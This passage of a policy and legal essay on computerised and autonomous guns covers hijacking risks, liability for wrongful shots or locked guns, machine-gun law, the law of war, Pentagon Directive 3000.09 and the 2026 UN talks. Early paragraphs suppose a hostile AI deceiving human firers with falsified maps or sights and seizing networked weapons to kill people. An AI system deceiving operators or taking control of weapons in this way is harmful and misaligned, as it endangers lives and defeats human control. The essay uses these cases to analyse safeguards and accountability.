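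Remote and autonomous weapons therefore carry different risks. An intruder can take over a remotely fired gun mid-mission, but its rightful operator can also refuse to shoot or call off an attack. An autonomous gun without a communications link is harder to take over, but nobody can recall it. A treaty that banned only networked weapons could make matters worse, because an army that wanted to keep its soldiers out of danger would have a reason to make its weapons autonomous. The author's wider ban avoids this problem but would be harder to verify, because inspectors can look for an antenna, whereas an automatic firing mode may be only a few lines of software. Outsiders still disagree about whether the sentry gun on the Korean border ever had such a mode.

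Requiring a human to fire the weapon helps less if the AI can deceive that person. A pilot who would never bomb a parliament might bomb a building that a falsified map labelled as an enemy headquarters, and a soldier might shoot a friend whom a networked sight marked as a threat. But the AI would have to fool each person separately, and some would notice, so this requirement would still slow an attack and limit its scale.

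The ban would also weaken armies that already depend on these weapons. Ukraine's ground robots hold positions that would otherwise need soldiers, and operators fire the robots' guns by radio. The author argues for acting early, while arsenals are small and armies have little invested in them, but large orders for turrets and the daily use of armed robots at the front have made that harder. Limiting only the most destructive networked weapons would weaken armies less than a complete ban, and would remove the weapons that a hostile AI could use to kill the most people.

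## Who is responsible for a shot, or for a refusal to fire?

The holder, owner and maker of a computerised gun may each bear some responsibility for a shot or a refusal to fire, as may the commander in an army or police force. To convict someone, a criminal court usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, while a civil court may order compensation for the victim on proof only of carelessness or a faulty product. American courts have hardly dealt with computerised guns, so lawyers have to adapt older rules, which vary between states.

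### The holder follows bad advice

Suppose the householder's advisory gun identifies her brother, standing in the hall, as a stranger, and she shoots him. In most American states she has a defence if she reasonably believed she needed deadly force to protect herself. Whether a gun's advice can make a mistaken belief reasonable is an open question. Her lawyer could point out that many ordinary people follow a machine when they are unsure, as Holbrook's participants did. A prosecutor could reply that a reasonable person would have called out or turned on the light.

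The gun's log may also be evidence against her. If the gun warned her that the figure could be a relative and she fired anyway, the log would show that she had been told of the risk, and recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk. But if the log also shows that the gun had given nine false warnings that month, a jury might understand why she ignored this one.

If she had borrowed the gun, its owner might share the blame. Someone who lends a gun to a person they know is unfit to use it can be liable for negligent entrustment. An owner who knew that the recognition software had stopped working and didn't mention it would have been careless in a similar way.

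The maker's responsibility depends mainly on product liability, the law on harm from faulty goods. The National Academies' *Owner-Authorized Handguns* records a workshop in the early 2000s at which Fischer, a law professor at the University of Missouri, explained how it applies to guns. A maker is not liable merely because guns are dangerous. The gun must have a defect, and the defect must cause physical harm while somebody uses the gun as intended. Fischer described three kinds:

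- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a badly soldered sensor in one pistol.
- A design defect makes every copy of the product too dangerous.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger and how to avoid it.

The householder's family would probably allege a design defect, because every copy of the software would have made the same mistake. They could also allege a warning defect. According to Fischer, a good warning catches the user's attention, explains the danger and tells the user how to avoid it. A label reading "advice may be wrong" does not tell the user how to avoid the danger. Bryant and Smith's participants shot about as many friends after learning that their map was out of date, so a court might reasonably expect a more practical warning, such as "ignore the advice in darkness".

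If the advice came from a remote server, the family would face another difficulty, because American courts have not agreed on when software by itself counts as a product. Software built into a pistol is easier to treat as part of the pistol.

A soldier who follows a false reading still has a duty not to attack civilians, but he breaks it knowingly only if he realises he is shooting at them. His commander may be more to blame. An officer who gives a device like Safe Shoot to half a unit and lets soldiers treat a green light as permission to fire creates a foreseeable danger to the half without it.

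### A lock blocks a lawful shot

Suppose a burglar attacks the householder with a crowbar, and her pistol fails to recognise her and stays locked. She has done nothing wrong, though the maker might try to reduce her compensation by showing that she had let the battery run down. If her husband had removed her from the list of users without telling her, she might have a claim against him instead.

She would first have to prove a defect. Fischer said that a court can sometimes infer one when a fairly new product fails to do its obvious job and nobody has misused it. If a new car's steering fails without warning, the car probably left the factory with a fault. The same failure after three years is much weaker evidence, because the fault may have arisen later. Her case would therefore be weak if the pistol had sat in a bedside drawer for ten years, as many do.

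A single refusal also doesn't prove the design is bad, since every lock of this kind will sometimes refuse its owner. Most states use a risk-utility test, which compares the danger of a design with the burden of making it safer, including any new dangers the change would create. Fischer's example was shatterproof glass in a car's side windows, which prevents cuts but can stop rescuers from reaching a trapped passenger.

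Invented figures show how this could defeat the householder's claim. Suppose that, across all the pistols a maker has sold, owners urgently need to fire 500 times and unauthorised people try to fire 1,000 times. The maker's design refuses 1% of owners and lets in 0.1% of other people, so it produces five false locks and one missed lock. A looser setting that refused 0.1% of owners and let in 2% of other people would produce an average of half a false lock and 20 missed locks. The householder can truthfully say that the looser setting would have cut her risk of a false lock by nine tenths. The maker can answer that it would have caused more than three times as many failures in total, and that an alternative has to be better overall.

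She must also prove that the lock caused her injury. That means persuading a jury that she would have fired in time, hit the burglar and stopped him.

If the gun belonged to a soldier or police officer, a superior would have chosen it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that American soldiers generally cannot sue their own government for injuries connected with their service. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) can also protect a military supplier from liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. If a soldier died because his rifle locked, his family might therefore have nobody to sue, even if everyone agreed that the lock was badly designed.

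### Suing the maker of a gun without a lock

A family can also sue the maker of an ordinary pistol if a child fires it, arguing that the maker should have fitted a lock. At the workshop, someone asked Fischer about a company that sells 20 ordinary models and one successful smart gun. He replied that the smart gun would not make the other 20 defective, just as antilock brakes on some cars did not make cars without them defective. But he thought this could change if the technology became very good and buyers came to expect every new handgun to recognise its owner.

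Courts judge a product by what was possible when the maker produced it. In *Hammond v. Colt Industries*, a 1989 Delaware case, a 13-year-old twirled a replica of a nineteenth-century revolver and shot himself in the head. His side argued that the gun should have had a modern safety device. The jury found for Colt because the old device had been state of the art when the original gun was made.

Other courts were more receptive. Dennis Henigan, of the gun-control group the Brady Center, told the National Academies workshop about *Perkins v. Wilkinson Sword*, in which Ohio's highest court held that a maker of cigarette lighters could be liable for leaving out a feasible childproofing system. In *Smith v. Bryco Arms*, a New Mexico appeals court allowed a similar argument about guns that lacked an indicator showing they were loaded and a device to stop them from firing without a magazine. Both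 features are much simpler than a fingerprint lock, and a maker could have added them with little risk of disabling the gun in an emergency.

In 2005 Congress restricted such suits by passing the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a version of a bill the workshop had discussed. The Act blocks most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over harm that results from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. It makes an exception for design and manufacturing defects, but the exception doesn't apply if somebody fired the gun by a deliberate act that was also a crime, because the Act treats that act as the only legal cause of the harm.

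The Illinois Supreme Court applied this limit in *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009). A 13-year-old had taken the magazine out of his father's Beretta pistol, thinking this made it safe, and shot and killed his friend. The friend's family blamed the pistol's lack of a magazine safety. The Supreme Court held that the Act protected Beretta because the boy had chosen to pull the trigger and a juvenile court had found that he committed involuntary manslaughter.

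A maker of locking guns could benefit from the same rule. If a thief defeats the lock and murders someone, the thief's crime probably shields the maker. If the lock stops an owner under attack from firing, nobody has misused that gun, so the maker is more exposed to liability. If the attacker also had a gun, though, the maker might argue that the harm came from the criminal misuse of the attacker's gun. The Act may therefore give makers a financial reason to let a gun fire when it is unclear whether it should lock. When Al-Ali proposed limited-target firearms in Verfassungsblog, he hoped liability rules would have the opposite effect.

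Courts also haven't tested whether a maker must update the software in guns it has already sold. Fischer said that makers have no duty to recall and improve a product that was not defective when they made it. That is sensible for a steel revolver, which the owner would have to post back. If a maker can correct its guns wirelessly, a court might expect it to do more, and a maker without that ability could more easily justify doing nothing.

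### Someone steps into a timed shot

Suppose a hunter with a timed-release rifle marks a deer, pulls the trigger and holds it. Two and a half seconds later, a walker comes out from behind a tree. The hunter tries to let go, but the rifle fires before his finger moves.

He could not have prevented the death in that last half-second, but he had decided earlier to begin a shot that might take several seconds. If the rifle was pointing across a footpath, that decision was careless and perhaps reckless. If he was in a fenced wood with no other people, he may have committed no crime. Hunters already have a duty to check what lies around and behind the target, and a longer delay widens the area they must check, because a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about four metres in three seconds.

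The walker's family could claim that the rifle's design was defective because it did not cancel an old approval or detect someone entering the line of fire. They could offer the jury a plausible alternative, such as a two-second limit on the shooter's approval, and the jury would have to weigh it against the long-range shots that the limit would prevent. The maker chose to allow the delay between approval and firing, and it could not justify that choice by arguing, as TrackingPoint's founder has, that the shooter is responsible for where the rifle points.

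The federal shield might prevent the hunter and the maker from sharing responsibility in the way the facts suggest. If a criminal court convicts the hunter of negligent homicide, the maker can argue that the Act blocks the design claim because the shot was caused by a deliberate trigger pull that was a crime. If the hunter was blameless, the family can proceed against the maker. However, the Illinois case concerned a boy who pulled an ordinary trigger, and a court could distinguish it from a case in which a computer chose when to fire.

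In a military unit, the officer who decided where soldiers may use the sight could share responsibility. Soldiers at a crowded checkpoint need either a short delay or an order to use the ordinary trigger.

State hunting rules address computerised shooting more directly. In 2005 a Texas website, Live-Shot, offered customers the chance to shoot animals with a rifle controlled over the internet. California and many other states responded by banning remote hunting. Arizona forbids hunters to use a "smart device". Its definition includes target-tracking systems and computer-linked triggers, and a timed-release rifle has both.

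These bans mainly protect fair hunting, in which the animal has a real chance to escape. They might not help the walker's family much, because breaking a rule usually counts as proof of negligence only if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of accident. But they show that lawmakers can regulate the release of a shot separately from the gun, without first defining artificial intelligence.

### What counts as a machine gun when software fires?

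Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot, without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". Since 1986, it has barred private individuals from owning newly made ones. The definition was written for guns with a trigger that a person operates.

Courts have already ruled on unusual triggers. In *United States v. Fleischli* (2002), a federal appeals court considered a gun with spinning barrels that fired while the user held down an electric switch. The court rejected the owner's argument that a switch was not a trigger. It treated whatever starts the firing sequence as the trigger, so the gun was a machine gun. In *United States v. Camp* (2003), another appeals court reached the same result for a rifle with a motor that repeatedly worked the original trigger after the user closed a switch.

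The Supreme Court read the phrase more narrowly in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). The case concerned bump stocks, which let a rifle slide back and forth so that its trigger repeatedly strikes the shooter's still finger. The justices held, six to three, that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun, because the trigger resets and works again for each round.

The table applies these decisions to computerised guns. None of the answers has been settled for a gun that chooses its own shots.

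| Set-up | What the person does | What the gun does | Machine gun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary timed release | Holds the trigger | Fires once | No |
| Repeating timed release | Holds the trigger | Fires every time the aim is right | Very probably |
| Approved firing | Presses a button once | Fires a burst | Very probably |
| Autonomous firing, one round | Switches the gun on | Fires once, then needs a person to reset it | Probably not |
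| Autonomous firing, many rounds | Switches the gun on | Fires whenever the software chooses | Probably, but open to argument |

The answer in the last row depends on what counts as the trigger. If it is the switch that arms the gun, as *Fleischli* and *Camp* suggest, every later round follows from a single function of the trigger. An owner could cite *Cargill* and argue that the trigger is instead the electrical signal for each round, so that 50 signals are 50 functions. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would make almost any electric machine gun legal.

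A more basic gap is that the definition of a machine gun probably doesn't cover the one-round gun, which can kill a person whom nobody chose to shoot. The law restricts machine guns because they fire many rounds from one human act, so the definition depends on how many rounds are fired, not on who or what decided to fire them.

### A gun that guards an empty house

The closest precedent for autonomous firing by a private owner's gun is a 1967 shooting in Iowa. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an unoccupied farmhouse that thieves had broken into several times. They tied a 20-gauge shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. When Marvin Katko, who had come to take old bottles and jars, opened the door, the gun shot him in the leg.

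In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld an award to Katko of $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, even though he had admitted to theft. An owner may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone merely to protect property, and may not use a device to do what would be unlawful in person.

Under this rule, the owner of an AI turret in an empty house is responsible for its shot as if they had fired it in person. No human life in the house is in danger, so the owner could not lawfully have used deadly force, and better recognition software would not change that. Someone who installs the gun on purpose also can't easily blame the maker when it fires.

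An occupied house is a harder case. If an armed man breaks in to kill a sleeping family, a person in the room could lawfully shoot him, so under *Katko* a device might be lawful too. California's Supreme Court took a stricter view in *People v. Ceballos* (1974), upholding a man's assault conviction after a pistol he had rigged to his garage door shot a 16-year-old in the face. The court observed that a person on the spot may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion" and endanger children, firefighters and police officers.

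A maker of AI turrets could argue that its gun has the discretion that a gun triggered by a wire on a doorknob lacks, because it can recognise a child or shout a warning. The argument has some force, but it would succeed only if the software could tell a killer from a drunk neighbour, and tests of models on threats and intentions give little reason to think it can. Until a court rules otherwise, a private owner should expect to carry the full risk.

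### The same mistake in a war

Suppose an army's sentry gun watches a fenced border strip. Its software classifies a running refugee as an attacker, the supervisor reacts too late, and the gun kills her. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, imposes three relevant duties. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises them, and the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets them out in detail. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts many of its rules.

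*Distinction* means attacking only combatants and military objects. Under the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A gun set to treat every human in the strip as an enemy reverses that presumption. The army could defend the setting only with strong evidence that no civilians go there, and would have to keep checking that this was still true.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the refugee had been a soldier with a family sheltering behind him, the gun would have had to apply this rule by estimating how many family members its bullets might hit and how much stopping one soldier was worth. An engineer could not program the military value in advance because it is not fixed.

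*Precaution* means doing everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is protected. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said in an interview in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* that a combatant may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires, and the weapon may fail to detect this. He considers the risk fairly limited for ships that shoot down missiles at sea, where the crew also supervises without approving each shot.

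The laws of war bind people and states, and a gun can't commit a war crime. The officers who place an autonomous gun, set its rules and switch it on therefore have to meet their legal duties beforehand, for the whole period in which it may fire. Switching it on for ten minutes during an assault is much easier to justify than leaving it on all winter.

Convicting one of those officers would still be difficult. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and the officer in this case wanted to stop soldiers. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but the gun is equipment, not a subordinate, so the officer is responsible only for using a weapon badly. If the supervisor was alert but had too little time, he has committed no crime either. The refugee's family would have a stronger case against the state, which is responsible for the actions of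 its armed forces even when no individual is guilty.

### What the Pentagon requires

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets further rules for American forces. The 2012 version aimed to reduce failures that lead to unintended attacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the causes it covered included human error, coding mistakes, malfunctions, loss of communications and enemy hacking. A different party could be responsible in each case, so an investigation would first have to establish the cause.

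The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It does not require a person to approve every shot. It also requires realistic testing, and anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

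Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some, including supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or vehicle by firing at equipment. A turret that shoots at drones above a base may therefore not need this approval, but one that selects people as targets would.

The directive does not ban autonomous guns. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Outsiders can't easily check how the Pentagon applies it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any individual weapon.

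On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review the new version every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued an update or what it contains, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the directive.

The memorandum makes commanders accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties. It doesn't set a standard for a wrongful shot at a foreign border, and it expressly gives no one a right to sue the government. It also requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system, or materially modify one without the government's approval. A maker that can no longer change its product has a good argument that the army is responsible for later mistakes, though the maker would still be responsible for the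 design it delivered.

Some suppliers have tried to use contracts to limit their part in such weapons. AP reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sought assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be able to use it in any way the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court.

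Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on a separate document, an April 2026 revision of the doctrine on choosing targets, that points towards less human approval. Its chapter on the future describes systems in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them, which is supervised firing, and says that fast warfare may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human always takes part in critical decisions.

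Congress may require humans to keep authority over lethal force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would do this. The provision would bind the Pentagon only if it were in the final law.

### Two more years of talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to a United Nations (2025) document, the convention's expert group had a mandate to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument.

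The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. States agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, and the expert group may recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" that states had at last agreed to develop one. But they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted finished by the end of 2026.

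Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so any one of them can block a new rule. In a committee of the UN General Assembly a month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations. The committee needs only a majority to pass a resolution, but its resolutions cannot bind the countries that build the weapons.

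The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and all those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a ban would make the fourth case much simpler. An officer who switched on a gun that targets people would break the law by doing so, and a prosecutor would not have to show what the officer knew about the refugee.

### Can everyone involved be blameless?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that people are fairly to blame for a machine's actions only if they can control or predict them, and that learning machines increasingly escape both. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument goes through the candidates one at a time:

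1. The programmers can't fairly take the blame if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it acts in ways they could not foresee.
2. The commander can't fairly take the blame for a target that the machine selected and the commander did not expect.
3. The machine can't take the blame, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can answer for each death.
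5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

The usual reply is to reject the second step. The commander need not have predicted this death to be responsible for it, because he knew the gun could make mistakes and switched it on anyway. A man who fires into a dark wood is likewise responsible for whoever he hits. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue instead that a weapon's fair distribution of risk matters most, and that regulators can control this through design standards.

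The refugee's death can support either side, depending on what the commander knew. If patrols had reported families crossing the strip and he left the gun on, the reply succeeds because he took an unjustified risk with their lives, and it makes no difference that software picked the victim. If the maker had hidden failed tests, the maker is to blame instead, so there is no gap in responsibility in that case either.

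Now suppose everybody was careful. The maker published honest error rates, patrols had found no civilians for years, and the commander had a strong military reason for using the gun. Then it is hard to name anyone who deserves punishment. Defenders of the gun can fairly say that the same is true of some artillery accidents, which nobody takes as proof that artillery is immoral. But a human sentry would have looked at the refugee and decided to shoot, and a court could have examined whether that decision was reasonable. With the gun, no person makes a judgement about her that could be at fault.

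The gap also looks smaller when deaths are counted over a year rather than one at a time. Suppose an army has 200 such guns, each reacts to 50 people a year, and the software wrongly kills one in every 1,000 of them. No officer could predict a particular death, but the army can expect ten wrongful deaths a year. Whoever approved the programme knowing that figure chose to accept those deaths and can fairly be asked to justify them. This answers Sparrow only in part, because criminal courts try individuals for particular killings and have no ready charge for approving an error rate.

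In practice, the supervisor may be blamed. Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones" uses that term because the nearest human absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A supervisor who had a stop button looks responsible to an inquiry, even if the gun fired 1.5 seconds after the alert, too soon for any human to understand the situation. An army could reduce this unfairness by recording who chose the delay before firing, since that person decided whether the button would be useful.

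Victims' families can receive compensation even if nobody is guilty. Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious wrongs by their autonomous weapons without proof of individual fault. The refugee's family would not have to find out whether the classifier, the patrol reports or the delay caused her death, and the army would have a financial reason to correct all three. Compensation would not satisfy people who believe that a person should answer for killing her, and for them the only remedy is to have a human decide whether to fire.
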